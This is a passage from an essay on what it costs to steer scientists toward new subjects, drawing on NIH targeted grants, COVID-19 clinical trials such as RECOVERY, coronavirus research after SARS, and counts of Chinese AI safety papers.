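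Hill and colleagues show that researchers who move far from their earlier work produce fewer highly cited papers, but this does not mean they should have stayed in their own fields. Citations are an imperfect measure of safety research. A newcomer's routine study of how long a virus survives on steel may give a hospital the one number it needs and never be highly cited.

### What a short move costs

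Most scientists who apply to the NIH can propose almost any topic. Sometimes the agency issues a "request for applications", which sets aside money for a subject it has chosen, and a special panel judges the proposals. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these requests to estimate what it takes to change a scientist's direction.

Members of Congress often press the NIH to issue a request on a particular disease, but the agency seldom limits a request to one topic. For example, after the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a request for "Countermeasures Against Select Pathogens", which covered many other microbes. NIH staff told Myers that they use requests to fill "portfolio gaps", subjects in which the agency has no active grants.

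Myers measured how close each request was to each scientist's earlier publications, using software that gives extra weight to rare terms that two documents share. About 140,000 scientists could have applied. Only about one in 1,800 of the roughly 20 million pairings of a scientist with a request led to an application. Myers then estimated how the chance of applying changed with the scientist's closeness to the subject and the money on offer. More money also attracts more competitors, which discourages some applicants, so he first predicted how many competitors each scientist would expect and adjusted for them. Without that adjustment, scientists seem much less interested in money than they are.

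Even after the adjustment, closeness to a request mattered far more than money. Being in the top 1 percent for closeness had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a close next project. Testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about as far from the virologist's last project as the average new project that scientists propose to the NIH. The two options differ in distance by one standard deviation, and the NIH would have to offer about four times as much expected funding for the more distant one to make the virologist equally willing to do either.

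Expected funding is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. Suppose the close project offers a 20 percent chance of $1.5 million, or $300,000 in expected funding. The distant one would have to offer $1.2 million in expected funding, such as a 40 percent chance of $3 million. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2023), put the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10 percent more money changes the closeness of a scientist's work by about 1 percent.

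Changing subject is difficult partly because it can require new laboratory equipment, and a single piece can cost more than $100,000. Specialists also know which questions are worth asking in their own field and would have to learn this again elsewhere. Myers may partly have measured scientists' distaste for the subjects, since the NIH tends to issue requests for applications on those that scientists neglect. His data also come from ordinary years in the 2000s, and scientists may need much less persuading to switch when people are dying.

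The NIH pays part of the price of getting scientists to change subject. Scientists who answered its requests for research on specific topics proposed work further from their earlier publications than other applicants did, but they were more likely to win, and their first-year awards were nearly 9 percent larger. The winners then published at least as much as scientists who had chosen their own topics. Myers concludes that targeted research may more than make up for its extra cost because more productive scientists apply for it.

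It is less clear whether grant winners stay with their new subject. Myers's slides report that redirections persist, but his analysis follows publications for only five years after the award decision, and a typical NIH research grant lasts four or five. Researchers who stayed only as long as the grant lasted would look the same as those who stayed for good. Chuck Dinerstein, a physician, quotes Myers's judgment in an earlier draft that "much larger, sustained levels of investments" would probably be necessary for meaningful long-run change (*How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*).

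### What this means for one funder or many

A funder can pay several specialists to make a small change of subject for what it would cost to persuade one outsider to make a large one, and the outsider's work will probably have less impact. The quickest method is therefore to find the people whose work is closest to the hazard and pay them first. This suits a central authority with a good register of who works on what, as Bush's office had when it surveyed American laboratories in 1940. The cost of large changes of subject also explains why a central announcement of new priorities does so little by itself.

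A pluralistic system is more likely to already have someone working on a subject close to a new risk. Acemoglu's model predicts that researchers will crowd into whatever pays now. Myers points out that high switching costs work against this by keeping some researchers in unfashionable fields, which benefits everyone else if those fields turn out to matter. These costs slow the response to a warning, but they also preserve a supply of specialists before it comes. A country with the right specialist can still have nobody willing to fund the work.

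The NIH may also be losing its means of asking researchers to work on particular subjects. By a former official's count, it published 756 funding announcements in 2024, 120 in 2025 and 14 by mid-March 2026 (*I Wrote Research Funding Announcements for NIH for 22 Years* (2026)). The institute responsible for infectious diseases had published almost none. A government funder can thus become worse at redirecting research while tightening its control over grants.

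### Trials during COVID-19

The large research response to COVID-19 seems to conflict with the idea that scientists are reluctant to change subject. The economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule found that a disease with a market four times as large usually attracts about twice as many clinical trials, but COVID-19 attracted between 4 and 26 times as many as its market size would predict. The total number of new trials rose by 38 percent in 2020, and trials for other diseases fell only a little (Agarwal and Gaule (2022), in *What Drives Innovation?*).

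The Economics Observatory, a British website on which economists explain research, suggests that altruism and reputation, as well as money, may have motivated researchers to change subject. How much their work had to change probably mattered too. A hospital doctor who gives an existing drug to patients with a new disease hardly has to change subject.

Agarwal and Gaule report that public research institutions ran about 70 percent of COVID-19 trials worldwide. *Funding sources of therapeutic and vaccine clinical trials for COVID-19 vs non-COVID-19* reports that, of 1,977 trials that began between January 2020 and August 2021, public sources funded 57.9 percent, industry funded 27.3 percent, and partnerships between them funded the rest. Most of the public institutions were separate universities and hospitals that could each design their own trials, so the large public share does not mean the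 response was centralized.

Many researchers designed COVID-19 trials that could not give useful answers. Janet Woodcock, a senior official at the US Food and Drug Administration, said the agency expected only about 6 percent of trial arms (groups of patients receiving the same treatment) to yield usable data. Many trials did not assign patients at random, and many others were too small or could not recruit enough patients. Woodcock called it "starvation in the midst of plenty", because large medical centers competed for patients while sick people elsewhere had no trial to join (Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Should Force Soul-Searching Over Fragmented US Clinical Trials System, Woodcock Says*). In January 2021 she was still criticizing small single-center trials. Applied Clinical Trials' *Where Are the Therapeutics to Combat COVID-19?* gives her figure then as 5 percent of more than 400 trials.

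Many British hospitals shared one large drug trial, RECOVERY. Two Oxford professors, Peter Horby and Martin Landray, designed it, and public funders paid for it. It enrolled its first patient on March 19, 2020. The country's chief medical officers wrote to hospitals asking them to enter patients and to avoid giving unproven drugs outside trials. The forms were short enough for staff to complete on a busy ward, and a computer assigned each patient at random to usual care or to one of several drugs.

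On June 5 the investigators announced that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that the FDA had authorized for emergency use in March, did not help hospital patients. On June 16, 89 days into the trial, they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives.

| Patients at the start | On dexamethasone | On usual care | Died within 28 days, dexamethasone | Died within 28 days, usual care |
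|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 324 | 683 | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| On oxygen only | 1,279 | 2,604 | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| On neither | 501 | 1,034 | 17.8% | 14.0% |

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one seen in each group of patients, a trial needs about 240 patients per arm for those on ventilators and about 3,500 per arm for those on oxygen only. No single hospital could have found the smaller benefit. The drug may also harm patients who need no oxygen, though that difference could be due to chance, so a small trial with the wrong mixture of patients might have rejected a useful treatment.

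Separate teams were testing steroids at the same time. When WHO combined seven trials in critically ill patients that September, 1,007 of the 1,703 patients came from RECOVERY and 696 from the other six trials. Several of the six had stopped early because of RECOVERY's result. Without it, they would have enrolled more patients but taken longer, and doctors would have gone on treating patients without good evidence in the meantime.

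The RECOVERY trial was only partly centralized. Britain's single health service made it easy to reach 176 hospitals, and officials, advised by experts, chose which drugs to test. But university researchers came up with the idea, and the chief medical officers asked hospitals to take part without requiring it. Like WHO's laboratory network in 2003, the trial depended on an organizer who could set a common question.

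In the United States, too, a public-private partnership formed a group on April 17, 2020, to write shared trial designs, and hoped to launch at least three of them within four or five months. RECOVERY had by then been enrolling patients for four weeks. A separate NIH trial had results before RECOVERY did, and on April 29 the agency announced that the antiviral drug remdesivir shortened patients' recovery. A pluralistic system can therefore produce a good trial quickly, but it also produces hundreds of poor ones that compete with it for patients.

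The American approach did better with vaccines. According to the Economics Observatory, an analysis of 200 candidates found that American ones reached laboratory and human testing faster than European ones. Operation Warp Speed, the US government's vaccine program, doesn't fully explain this, because it began in May 2020 (Reagan-Udall Foundation, *COVID-19 Lessons Learned*, 2022) and the American company Moderna had started injecting volunteers in March.

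### Coronavirus research after SARS

Scientists moved quickly into SARS research during the 2003 emergency, but many did not stay. Hongkui Deng, who had suspended his stem cell work at Peking University to study SARS, returned to it and is now best known for using chemicals to turn ordinary mouse cells into stem cells. The number of SARS papers peaked within about two years of the outbreak, then fell until the discovery of MERS, a related disease, revived the field in 2012.

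Large drug companies were wary from the beginning. WHO declared the outbreak over in July 2003, before anyone could test a vaccine on people at risk, and nobody knew whether the disease would return. A company that developed a vaccine might have had no patients to test it on and no customers. SARS soon had no market, and by Agarwal and Gaule's rule, even a disease with a hundredth of the usual market attracts only a tenth of the usual trials.

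Government support took the work a little further, to small human trials. Sinovac, a Chinese company with state backing, tested a SARS vaccine on 36 volunteers in 2004, and the NIH tested a different one on 10 volunteers soon afterward. Neither vaccine went on to larger trials, so the Chinese and American governments lost interest at almost the same stage.

In 2016 a team under Peter Hotez in Houston had another SARS vaccine ready to test in people. Hotez told Congress in March 2020 that the team could not find anyone to pay for the trial. American researchers have many possible funders, but that did not help here because the funders all seem to have made the same judgment about a disease that had disappeared.

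Coronavirus research shrank but did not stop. The consumer group Public Citizen counted nearly $700 million in NIH spending on coronaviruses between the SARS outbreak and early 2020. That was about $40 million a year, just over 0.1% of the agency's budget, but it kept a few specialist laboratories open. Ralph Baric in North Carolina and Mark Denison in Tennessee had studied coronaviruses since before 2003, and in 2017 they and their colleagues reported that remdesivir worked against several coronaviruses in the laboratory. The same year, scientists studying MERS published a way of holding the virus's spike protein in the right shape for a vaccine. Moderna and Pfizer used the method in their COVID-19 vaccines in 2020.

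The NIH had paid for these specialists' work for many years before it could know which of them would be needed. This fits the measurements well. People who had always worked on coronaviruses had little reason to leave, since changing fields was hard, while visitors such as Deng could return to skills they already had.

Some of the Chinese work lasted too. Shi Zhengli of the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a member of the team that traced SARS-like viruses to horseshoe bats in 2005, kept sampling bats for more than a decade. Her group reported in 2013 that it had grown a live bat virus closely related to the SARS virus. In 2017 it described a cave in Yunnan whose bats collectively carried all the genetic parts of the SARS virus. From 2014 the group also received American money through an NIH grant that later became controversial, so China's most persistent line of SARS research did not depend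 on Chinese state funding alone.

Specialists at these laboratories stayed on the subject in both countries, but the laboratories are too few to show whether work lasted longer in China. Work there declined despite the mobilization of 2003. Chinese researchers also had the advantage of living near the bats, which would have kept some of them on the subject under almost any system.

In both countries, SARS research had neither the guaranteed market that the Montreal Protocol gave CFC substitutes nor money on the scale of the American wartime medical program.

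### Chinese papers on AI safety

Researchers in China are now turning to the safety of the most capable AI systems. Concordia AI, a research organization in Beijing, keeps a database of Chinese technical papers on the subject. It recorded a few papers a month in 2023 and 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026.

Part of this growth reflects the growth of AI research as a whole. According to Stanford University's AI Index, researchers worldwide published about 242,000 AI papers in 2023, and China produced about 23 percent of them, or roughly 4,700 a month. At that rate, 55 safety papers a month would be 1.2 percent of China's total, up from about 0.1 percent. The true share is lower, because China's output has grown since. But if the monthly count of safety papers rose from 5 to 55, their share at least doubled unless total output grew more than fivefold in three years. By that test, the shift toward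 safety is real, though still small.

There is no good American figure to compare with it. The closest is a count by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which found about 30,000 papers related to AI safety worldwide between 2017 and 2022. About 40 percent had American authors and 12 percent Chinese ones. The Chinese share works out to about 50 papers a month, many times what Concordia AI recorded in 2023. The two organizations are clearly counting different things, so comparing their figures would not show which country moved faster.

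It is just as hard to tell what caused the Chinese growth. The government has called for safer AI, but the universities and companies that write the papers also read the same foreign research as everyone else, and chatbots drew worldwide attention to the subject from late 2022. Researchers who already train language models don't have to change subject much to test whether the models can be tricked into giving dangerous advice. Hill and colleagues' measure would probably score many of these changes near zero, which would help explain why the growth was so fast. Counting the researchers who publish a second and third safety paper would show how many have stayed. That is now a better measure than the number of papers, because AI tools have made papers quicker to write.
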